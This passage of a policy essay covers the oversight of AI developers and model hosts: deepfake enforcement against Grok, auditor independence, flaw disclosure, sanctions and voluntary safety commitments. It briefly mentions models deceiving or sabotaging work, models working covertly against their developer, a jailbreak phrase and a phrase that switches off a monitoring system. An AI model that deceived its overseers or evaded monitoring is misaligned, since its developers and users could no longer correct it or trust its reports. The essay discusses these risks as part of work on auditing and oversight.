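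The Grok case involved several of these levers. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in January over explicit deepfakes of herself. At Ofcom's request, British courts can order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from a platform, or internet providers to block it. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* reports that when an EU ban on "nudifier" tools took effect in December, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they protected users from such tools. App stores and search engines can cut off many small operators at once, including some that a regulator would struggle to find.

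A body that can order a correction or impose a penalty will normally want to repeat an outsider's work before acting on it. Ofcom (2026) said in a May statement that when it looked into hate and terror content on social media, it took evidence from eight expert groups, including CCDH, and reviewed it independently. An outside finding is therefore most useful if it comes with its raw data, dates and method. The Commission's order to preserve Grok documents was also meant to keep evidence available for checking, because an investigator who arrives a year later can't examine records that the company has deleted.

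### Why sanctions usually start small

The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that those that lasted tended to punish in steps. A first offence brought a small penalty, which grew if the person reoffended or did serious damage. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone breaking the rules for the common land might simply demand some cash or sake.

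The offender learned from the small penalty that others had noticed, and everyone else learned that the rule was in force. The small penalty also allowed for honest mistakes and emergencies. A ruinous fine for taking extra water in a drought might have turned a generally loyal farmer against the arrangement.

For the twelve hosts, a ladder of sanctions might run from a private notice to a public note, a lower ranking on the marketplace, suspension until the host passes a retest, and finally delisting. Hiding evidence or causing serious injury should let the monitor skip the lower steps. Ostrom's farmers knew each other and couldn't easily move their fields, but a delisted host can reopen under another name. Graduated sanctions therefore work on hosts only if someone keeps a record that links past violations to the people behind each company.

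The most severe sanctions also require the most proof and do the most damage to bystanders. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It says it is unlikely to routinely seek court orders to block sites, because of the effect on free expression. A marketplace that delists a host also interrupts service for every customer who was satisfied with that host.

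The DSA's record fits this pattern. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reports 20 preliminary findings of violations and fines against three companies: €550 million for AliExpress, €200 million for Temu and €120 million for X. Some of the other cases are still running, and companies have settled others by changing their services. The Commission dropped one case against Facebook and Instagram after their owner, Meta, promised changes such as easier reporting of illegal content.

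Even a fine may not end a dispute, and a company can correct a fault while denying it in court. The Commission fined X in December 2025, after a two-year investigation into matters unrelated to Grok's images. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X asked an EU court to annul the decision, and that the US government applied in September 2026 to support X's case. Meanwhile, the Commission had approved X's plan for complying with the law (*EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, MediaPost, 2026).

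Agreed commitments are quicker than fines, but their targets have to measure the right thing. In May, X promised Ofcom that it would review UK users' reports of suspected illegal hate and terror content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. It also agreed to provide quarterly figures for a year. The first set met both targets, but in October Ofcom still had concerns about whether X was taking illegal content down effectively. The targets only cover the speed of review, so a platform could meet them while rejecting every report. Ofcom is checking X's figures against its own tests.

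### A complaint about the wording of a safety framework

The Grok images were public, and few people defended them. Outsiders had a much harder time judging the complaint that the Midas Project, a US watchdog group, made against OpenAI in February 2026. The complaint relied on California's SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as high-risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against such a model acting deceptively or sabotaging work, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't do. It said it was confident it had complied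 with the law.

Both sides agreed that OpenAI had released the model without applying the safeguards. They disagreed about what a passage written by OpenAI meant, and about an ability that outsiders could test only partly. Sending more requests to the model would not have settled what the passage meant. A monitor can reduce such disputes by asking developers to clarify vague promises before the next release, when neither side yet knows whom the answer will favour.

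The Midas Project couldn't sue under SB 53, because only California's attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The office doesn't have to explain why it doesn't act on a complaint, so if it says nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it disagreed, lacked evidence or had other priorities.

### Public powers behind an outside finding

SB 53 also lets outsiders act more directly. The California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports of critical safety incidents, must also accept reports from the public, so a monitor can report an incident that a developer has missed or concealed. The legal definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, though. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, for instance, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Sidhu and colleagues note that New York's RAISE Act now uses the same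 definition. An earlier version of that act would have tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

In the EU, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require the provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model, and can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, and companies that build products on a model can file complaints about its provider. Other monitors can take their evidence to the panel or to one of these companies.

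These powers might have filled part of the gap in the Grok case. AI Forensics pointed out in January that the DSA didn't cover Grok's own website and apps. But xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and so had promised to identify risks including child abuse material and intimate images made without consent. AI Forensics urged the Commission's AI Office to investigate whether xAI had kept that promise. The power to fine would not take effect for another seven months, and the case that the Commission opened in January rests on the DSA.

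### Reporting flaws safely

Some findings are dangerous to publish. Suppose a monitor discovers a phrase that makes all twelve hosts' copies of the assistant answer forbidden requests. Publishing the phrase at once would let anyone use it, but telling only the developer would leave the hosts exposed, because a new set of weights doesn't change the copies they already run.

Software security has a routine for this called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the company privately, they agree on a deadline, and the finder publishes after the repair or at the deadline. AI has lacked an equivalent. At the 2024 workshop that Stanford HAI describes, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a version for AI flaws. It includes fuller documentation of each model, automatic verification of reported flaws, a process for settling disputes, and a scope that changes as people find new uses for a system.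 Disputes are more likely than with ordinary software flaws, such as a bug that reveals passwords, because people can disagree about whether an answer is biased or too helpful.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea, proposing a standard form for flaw reports, company programmes that accept more than security bugs, and a shared system for sending each report to every organisation it concerns. In the twelve-host case, the monitor would file one report, which would go to the developer and all twelve hosts. The hosts could add a filter while the developer retrained the model, and the monitor could publish once most hosts had passed a retest. The date should be fixed at the start so that one slow host can't delay publication indefinitely.

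Researchers also need protection, because looking for flaws can break a company's terms of service. In an earlier paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue researchers who work in good faith and follow disclosure rules. The second, a technical safe harbour, is not to suspend their accounts for that work. A company might fear that criminals would pose as researchers, so the paper suggested that independent bodies could vet applicants, or that suspended researchers could appeal.

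Existing protections for testers leave gaps. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council told the workshop that laws covering security tests need to explicitly cover tests for discrimination, toxicity and other harmful output. Bug bounty programmes, which pay people for reporting flaws, have reduced the legal risk for participants, according to Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs such programmes. This protection applies only to flaws that the company receiving the reports has agreed to hear about.

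The DSA goes beyond voluntary promises by obliging very large platforms to give researchers access to data. The Commission fined X partly for failing to do this, according to a Commission statement reprinted by IT-Online. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research on such images by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch. However, the duty covers a platform's data, so it doesn't give anyone a right to test a chatbot, and it doesn't apply to small hosts.

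A company's promise also can't override criminal law. Ofcom notes that it is illegal in the UK to possess sexual images of children, even if they are computer-generated. Since 6 February 2026, it has also been illegal to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent. A British monitor that retested Grok with a stranger's photograph could therefore commit this offence itself.

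There are safer methods. A tester could use a photograph of an adult who has agreed to take part, and tell the chatbot that the person has not consented. For images of children, Bouchaud examined only pictures that @Grok had already posted, and did not republish them. AI Forensics passed suspected child abuse material to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French organisation officially recognised under the DSA as a "trusted flagger" for identifying and reporting such material. A monitor would need explicit permission from the state to deliberately request child abuse material.

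## Who pays and appoints the monitor, and who controls publication

When an operator hires its own auditor, the auditor has reasons to be lenient even if nobody offers a bribe. Suppose one of the twelve hosts needs a yearly audit of rule 1, which requires it to serve the named model. The conflict of interest develops as follows:

1. The host chooses among several auditors, and will probably avoid one that is known for failing its clients.
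2. It pays the auditor a fixed fee, so the auditor earns more by testing less.
3. It agrees the scope, and could leave out an endpoint that it sells through a reseller.
4. It reads the draft, and may ask for softer wording or keep the report private.
5. It decides whether to hire the same auditor next year.

The auditor knows from the start that it may lose years of fees if it reports a violation, but will lose nothing by wrongly passing the host unless somebody rechecks the work.

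Money is only one source of dependence. An evaluator that takes no fee still needs the company to grant it access, and may avoid a finding that would end that access. Evaluators who hope to work at the company have a reason to be lenient, and those who used to work there may be judging a friend's work. A company that controls publication can also withhold the results of even a thorough and honest investigation. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for the others. For example, a public fund could pay the evaluator's whole salary, but the company could still refuse access.

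### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence that changing auditors' incentives works comes from a two-year experiment at factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. As safeguards, the scheme already required audit teams to renew their certification every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports. But plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study,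 cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

The sample consisted of 473 small and medium-sized plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Random assignment put 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the average cost of the work and a small profit.
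- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. These were the back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

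Late in the second year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at some plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported 7% of plants as over the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but 59% of the colleges' readings were over it. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
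| The same, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings within the limit in audits compared with back-checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Fifteen firms worked under both systems in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that it reported more violations at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting more honest firms.

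The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The rise was small partly because many plants started far over the limit. At plants that discharged wastewater without further treatment, one measure of organic pollution averaged 191 mg per litre, and the limit was 30. A drop of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 mg per litre, so a typical plant would still have been over the limit.

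Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those extreme readings were genuine.

Because the researchers introduced the new system as a package, they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers had not randomised that part separately. They argue that the parts depend on each other, because an auditor could collect the higher fee and still take a side payment from the plant if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still attract work without random assignment. The package also didn't change the share of plants that filed no audit, which was about three in ten in both groups.

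### What could carry over to AI

A marketplace could copy most of this for the hosts it lists. It could collect a fee from every host, assign each host an auditor at random, pay the auditors from the pooled fees, and have a second monitor check their results by sending new requests to a fifth of the endpoints. If an auditor invented ten results, the chance that at least one would be rechecked is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

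The marketplace would have to do the back-checks before the host's configuration changed, and allow for random variation in the answers. But both monitors would measure roughly the same thing, as the auditors and the colleges did in Gujarat.

An assessment of a frontier developer is much harder to repeat. Apollo, for example, asked whether OpenAI's training encouraged models to work covertly against their developer. No instrument measures this, and no law sets a limit for it. Two honest teams could read the same documents, interview the same people and disagree. The second team's work might also cost as much as the first's. If evaluators earned a bonus for agreeing with a second team, they would have a reason to guess the conventional answer and leave out unusual findings.

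Parts of such an assessment can still be checked. A second team could rerun the code, reread a random sample of transcripts and ask interviewees whether the notes are accurate. Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman in which whoever commissions the inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, a trusted third party could plant a harmless gap in a company's monitoring and see whether the evaluator finds and reports it. An evaluator might miss the gap through lack of skill, so one failure wouldn't prove leniency, but an evaluator that privately noted the gap and didn't report it would need to explain the omission.

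Random assignment also requires a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 34 to 42 active audit firms. In October, only METR was in Anthropic's highest tier of evaluators, so random assignment within that tier would always have selected METR.

The Gujarat regulator was also willing to punish plants. In the year before the experiment, it cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the plants that later submitted audits. Honest reports would probably have had less effect on pollution if nobody had acted on them.

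### The evaluators' position in late 2026

METR refused payment for its investigation at OpenAI, which reduced its dependence on money but not its need for access. At a California Senate hearing in October, METR's Rif Saurous said auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes state legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had heard from evaluators that they had to be careful because they wanted companies to let them back in. These accounts are significant because they come from evaluators themselves, though neither shows that an evaluator has softened a finding.

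Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares AI evaluation to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that offers some evidence of this kind of bias. It looked at companies rated by two agencies, one paid by bond issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

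Evaluation teams are also tiny compared with the companies. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's team for OpenAI have six people each. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, roughly guessed that the 1,386 signatories of a petition about the pace of AI development were 8–10% of all employees at frontier laboratories (thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). That would make about 14,000 to 17,000 employees in total. A team of six can't read everything, so it relies on employees to tell it where to look.

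### Who decides what the public reads

According to an opinion article in the Financial Express, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants evaluators to publish key findings without the company having editorial control, and OpenAI has called for editorial independence. But contracts can still restrict publication, as with the limits on what Apollo may publish from its conversations with OpenAI's staff.

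A company needs some say before publication because it may spot a factual error or a detail that would help an attacker. The article proposes letting the company correct facts and supply more evidence while the evaluator keeps control of the technical conclusions. An independent reviewer with security expertise would decide which dangerous details to leave out. The public version would still include the conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any serious disagreement. For example, if an evaluator found a phrase that switched off a monitoring system, it could publish how often the phrase worked but not the phrase itself.

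The agreement should also set a time limit for the company's review and stop the company from publishing only the reports it likes. Suppose a system has a serious fault that any one audit has a 20% chance of missing. A company that commissioned five independent audits would have a 67% chance of getting at least one clean report (1 − 0.8⁵). If it published only that one, readers couldn't know about the other four. In New York, some employers paid for bias audits and then didn't post them. A public register that recorded each audit when it began would show that reports were missing.

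More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. They also suggested giving several evaluation groups the same access as the company's own safety staff. This would make it harder for a company to bury a finding, because if it silenced one group, the others could still report the same fault.

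### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators need a company's employees to talk to them, and the company can pressure those employees without changing the evaluator's contract. This is why the dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in October attracted so much attention. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal, in a report quoted by thezvi, that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

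One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

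Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, wrote that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang, the third researcher, wrote that remaining staff would conclude they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

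Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes OpenAI's 9 October statement at length. The company said a thorough investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said it had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what they had described in their open letter, but did not say what that breach was. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and said it generally kept employment matters private.

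Outsiders can't settle this on the published evidence. Companies have legitimate reasons to punish leaks and keep personnel files private, but a company that wanted to discourage contact with evaluators could give the same explanation. Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext for pulling back from METR. OpenAI instead signed an agreement with METR in November, which counts against their prediction but is little evidence of why they lost their jobs.

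Clearer rules would reduce the risk of another dispute like this. An evaluation agreement could list what employees may discuss and name someone outside the company to review any proposed punishment for talking to the evaluator. Employees would know the limits, and the company could show which one an employee had crossed.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it improves | What it leaves unsolved |
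|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | The company no longer pays its own auditor | The company may still choose the auditor and control access |
| Random assignment | The company can't shop for a lenient auditor or drop a strict one | It requires several qualified auditors |
| Accreditation | Unqualified auditors can't take the work | Accredited auditors still compete for clients |
| A body that audits the auditors | Auditors risk punishment for bad work | The body needs access to the original evidence |
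| Disclosure of ties | Readers can judge possible bias | The ties remain |

Siegel-Singh favours a pool funded by companies and governments, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. But if contributions were voluntary, a developer that supplied half the money could threaten to withdraw after an unfavourable report. A compulsory levy would prevent this.

Avani Desai (2026, *Schellman CEO*) points out that the White House accord on AI safety calls for independent assessments but doesn't define independence or specify who is qualified. An evaluator could help design a company's safety controls and then assess them. Desai wants assessors to be accredited, disclose commercial ties before they start, and undergo independent quality review. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter entry requirements could benefit it, but her example is a real conflict of interest.

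Accreditation alone is probably weak. Gujarat's auditors had to be certified and could lose their certificates, yet false reports were common while plants chose and paid them. Losing certification became a greater threat once someone was rechecking the readings. In 2002, the US Congress put the auditors of listed companies under a nonprofit corporation that decides who may audit, investigates auditors and sets fines, but companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator had argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require this. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

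For AI companies, I expect the most good to come from combining pooled funding with having an outside body assign the monitor, and I expect disclosure to be easy to add.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to meet a legal requirement, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries more about voluntary audits that companies stage to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent them.

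### California's two laws and the November report

California has begun to regulate AI auditors but does not yet require anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing them, for instance over conflicts of interest or false statements in audit reports.

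A verification organisation may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. It must reach its conclusions free of the company's control and report any relevant changes in its funding to the agency and the legislature every year. The law states explicitly that no developer or operator has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court may consider an audit that followed the state's standards, but the audit isn't conclusive.

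SB 813's ban on payment by result removes the crudest form of pressure on the auditor. But the company still picks the auditor, as in Gujarat's old system but not its new one, so the auditor still has reason to fear losing the next contract.

The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of auditors who assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that SB 813 gave the agency until the start of 2028, but that Newsom ordered it to publish the application requirements and criteria by 1 May 2027 and to finish key work on the registry by 1 December 2027.

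Newsom also asked four experts for stronger measures, and released their report on 18 November. The experts recommend compulsory independent testing and licences for auditors, which the state could revoke if an auditor lost its independence or expertise. They also want the state to consider having officials assign evaluations, so that AI companies no longer hire their own auditors. This would bring California much closer to the system that worked in Gujarat. Another proposal would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, but it would help someone in Korbak's position only if it covered ordinary conversations with evaluators as well as formal warnings of danger.

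The experts recommend partly funding CalCompute, a public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. This could work against their other recommendations, because if audits stayed voluntary, the surcharge would make them more expensive and companies might buy fewer. All the recommendations need legislation, and lawmakers could not introduce bills until 7 December.

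### Rules in twenty other jurisdictions

Elsewhere, binding rules seldom address who appoints the evaluator. The working paper *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules as of 30 July in the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. It covers risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law.

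Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally requires developers to have their models evaluated, so none has a binding rule that such evaluations must be independent. Many have public bodies that evaluate AI, which don't rely on developers' fees. But Schwab and colleagues found that almost all of these bodies lack the power to act on their findings. They can publish a warning or pass it to a regulator, but if the developer is in another country, there may be no regulator with power over it.

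## Why operators break, dilute or leave voluntary standards

Few of the rules that Schwab and colleagues mapped are binding, so most shared standards for AI depend on operators choosing to follow them. An operator that cares only about money will follow a standard only if it expects cheating to cost at least as much as it saves.

### When cheating pays

Let G be the operator's gain from a violation, i the probability of an inspection, d the probability that an inspection detects the violation, and F the penalty. A purely self-interested operator complies when

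i × d × F ≥ G

Suppose one of the twelve hosts in the earlier example could save $100,000 a year by breaking rule 1 and serving a cheaper model. A monitor inspects a fifth of the hosts each year, and an inspection has a 50% chance of catching a violation. The host has a 10% chance of getting caught each year (0.2 × 0.5), so the penalty has to be at least $1 million to offset the savings. A fine of $100,000 would cost the host only $10,000 a year on average.

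Better detection reduces the penalty required. Testing returned text costs very little, so the monitor could test all twelve hosts every year. If the tests caught 90% of violators, a penalty of about $111,000 would be enough. For violations that outside tests can't reveal, such as a skipped safety evaluation, the monitor needs either frequent inspections of internal records or very large penalties.

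### Why membership limits the penalty

A voluntary scheme can't impose a penalty larger than membership is worth, because the operator can leave. Suppose a marketplace gives a badge to hosts that promise to follow rule 1, and the badge earns each host an extra $300,000 a year in profit. If the marketplace demanded a $1 million fine, the host would give up the badge instead of paying. The table shows what each choice is worth to the host on average, assuming a host caught breaking the rule loses the badge and that year's extra profit.

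| Host's choice | 10% chance of getting caught | 50% chance of getting caught |
|---|---|---|
| Join and follow the rule | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Join and cheat | $270,000 | $150,000 |
| Stay out | $0 | $0 |

With a 10% chance of getting caught, joining and cheating is the most profitable choice. The badge then attracts hosts that don't intend to follow the rule. Honest membership is at least as profitable as cheating only if the chance of getting caught is one third or more (100,000/300,000).

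A longer expulsion gives a host more to lose. A host that lost the badge for ten years would give up $300,000 in the first year and $200,000 in each of the next nine, or $2.1 million before interest. Even a 10% chance of that loss outweighs a $100,000 gain. However, a long expulsion is a deterrent only if the host can't rejoin under another name.

The marketplace could also require a $1 million deposit, which a host would forfeit for a proven violation. An honest host expects to get the deposit back, so joining costs it only the lost interest and the risk of a false accusation. With one inspection every five years and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the expected loss from false accusations is about $10,000 a year. But small hosts might not have $1 million available, and the scheme would need a legally enforceable contract.

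### What the calculation leaves out

Companies also care about their reputation. A host expelled from a scheme may lose customers who read about the expulsion, even if they had never noticed its badge. These losses can be much larger than any fine in the scheme's rules if the monitor publishes its findings and customers can switch to another host.

The calculation also leaves out professional norms. Many engineers would refuse to falsify a test record even if nobody would ever find out, and many managers keep promises because they think they should. A scheme without penalties can therefore still achieve something in most organisations.

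Larger penalties also do little about honest errors. The engineer whose vLLM installation made 218 successful tool calls instead of 1,286 already had every reason to want it to work. A clear test report would have helped him find the missing marker.

Voluntary standards fail often enough that operators' incentives matter. Some operators never join, some join only for the label, and some make promises too vague to break. Others rewrite a promise once it becomes inconvenient, or abandon it because they are losing ground to careless competitors.

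### Operators that never join

A voluntary standard does not bind operators that never accepted it. Some web crawlers, for example, routinely ignore robots.txt. The operators that would have to change the most also have the least reason to join.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework. Hosts around the world run both companies' open-weight models, so the commitments do not cover a large part of the market.

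A company that stays out of a voluntary standard may still have high standards of its own. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting at which six other companies signed the White House accord on AI safety in September 2026, but he did not sign it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft has published its own safety framework and may well follow some of the accord's terms, but a monitor can't hold it to those terms because it never agreed to them.

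### Members that join for the label

Six companies had signed the Seoul commitments but not published a framework when Stelling and colleagues did their review: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. They got the publicity of signing without doing the promised work. Some may have meant to do it but lacked the staff, but either way outsiders had no published framework to check them against.

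The best-known evidence of this problem comes from the chemical industry. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, which committed its members to codes on matters such as pollution prevention and plant safety. In its early years, the programme required no outside audits and had no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

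Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the effect of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that US plants had to report to the government. Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to belong to the programme. After it began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

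King and Lenox could not assign companies to the programme at random, so something else, such as the larger size of its members, could explain their slower improvement. The data also covered only emissions, and the programme had other concerns. However, the results fit the calculation for the marketplace badge. A company with a poor record gained the most from the label and risked little by doing nothing more. The association later required members to obtain independent certification.

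### Promises too vague to break

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights against theft and encourage outsiders to report flaws. The government created no mechanism for checking whether the companies kept their commitments.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check from public documents whether companies had kept their commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. A company got a point for an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 contained enough evidence. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the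 whole team discussed the rest.

The average score was about 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest average, at 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it. (The results section of the paper gives 22.9%, but the scores it reports for individual companies are consistent only with 17%.)

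A zero means only that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence that a company kept its promise, and most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish any. Security is especially awkward to score this way because a detailed description of a company's defences could help an attacker. Some signatories also do little model development, so they may have few weights to protect. But at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators on weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

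The scoring method could also be generous. Companies that made no audio or image models automatically passed the indicators on watermarking such content. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child exploitation. The companies had promised little more than to protect children, so the researchers gave credit for any constructive step.

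The scores also don't measure how much the commitments changed companies' behaviour. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, for example, but they would probably have done that anyway to attract customers. Wang, Huang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, explaining what they did for each one and what they changed.

### What safety frameworks promise about outside checks

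The frameworks that companies published after Seoul are longer and more specific, but they contain few firm promises about outside checks. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% if the framework didn't mention the practice to 100% if it met the highest standard. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

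| Outside check | Highest scores |
|---|---|
| External audit or review | G42 90%, Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50% |
| Outsiders repeat the company's tests of a model's abilities | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25% |
| Outsiders confirm that security against theft is sufficient | Anthropic and OpenAI 25% |
| Outsiders confirm that safeguards against misuse are sufficient | OpenAI and G42 25% |
| The company promises not to interfere with outside findings | All twelve 0% |

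Anthropic scored 75% for roughly yearly reviews of whether it had followed its procedures, not whether those procedures reduced risk. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, promised yearly external audits. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so G42's high score is not wholly independent evidence. A company that isn't developing the most capable models may also find strict promises easier to make, because it faces less pressure to carry them out.

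These scores are based on documents, and a company can do more or less than it promises in its document. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let in outside evaluators on terms that go beyond parts of the frameworks compared here. xAI, however, released Grok 4 without the usual document describing the model and its test results, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

Companies may have good-faith reasons for making so few firm promises. Stelling and colleagues distinguish two uses for a framework. A company still learning to manage new risks may reasonably want room to change its mind, but a regulator or customer who wants to hold the company to account needs wording that the company could clearly violate. Current frameworks suit the first use much better.

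### Promises that change when they become inconvenient

An operator can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it first. In February 2025, xAI committed in its framework to letting outside teams test its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it "may" give vetted outside teams unredacted copies of certain publications. xAI also replaced its promise to immediately notify law enforcement with a statement that it "may notify" them.

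xAI also removed specific thresholds for dangerous abilities that had appeared in its draft. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. The removal may have had another reason, but an outsider could no longer use those thresholds to argue that the model needed stronger safeguards.

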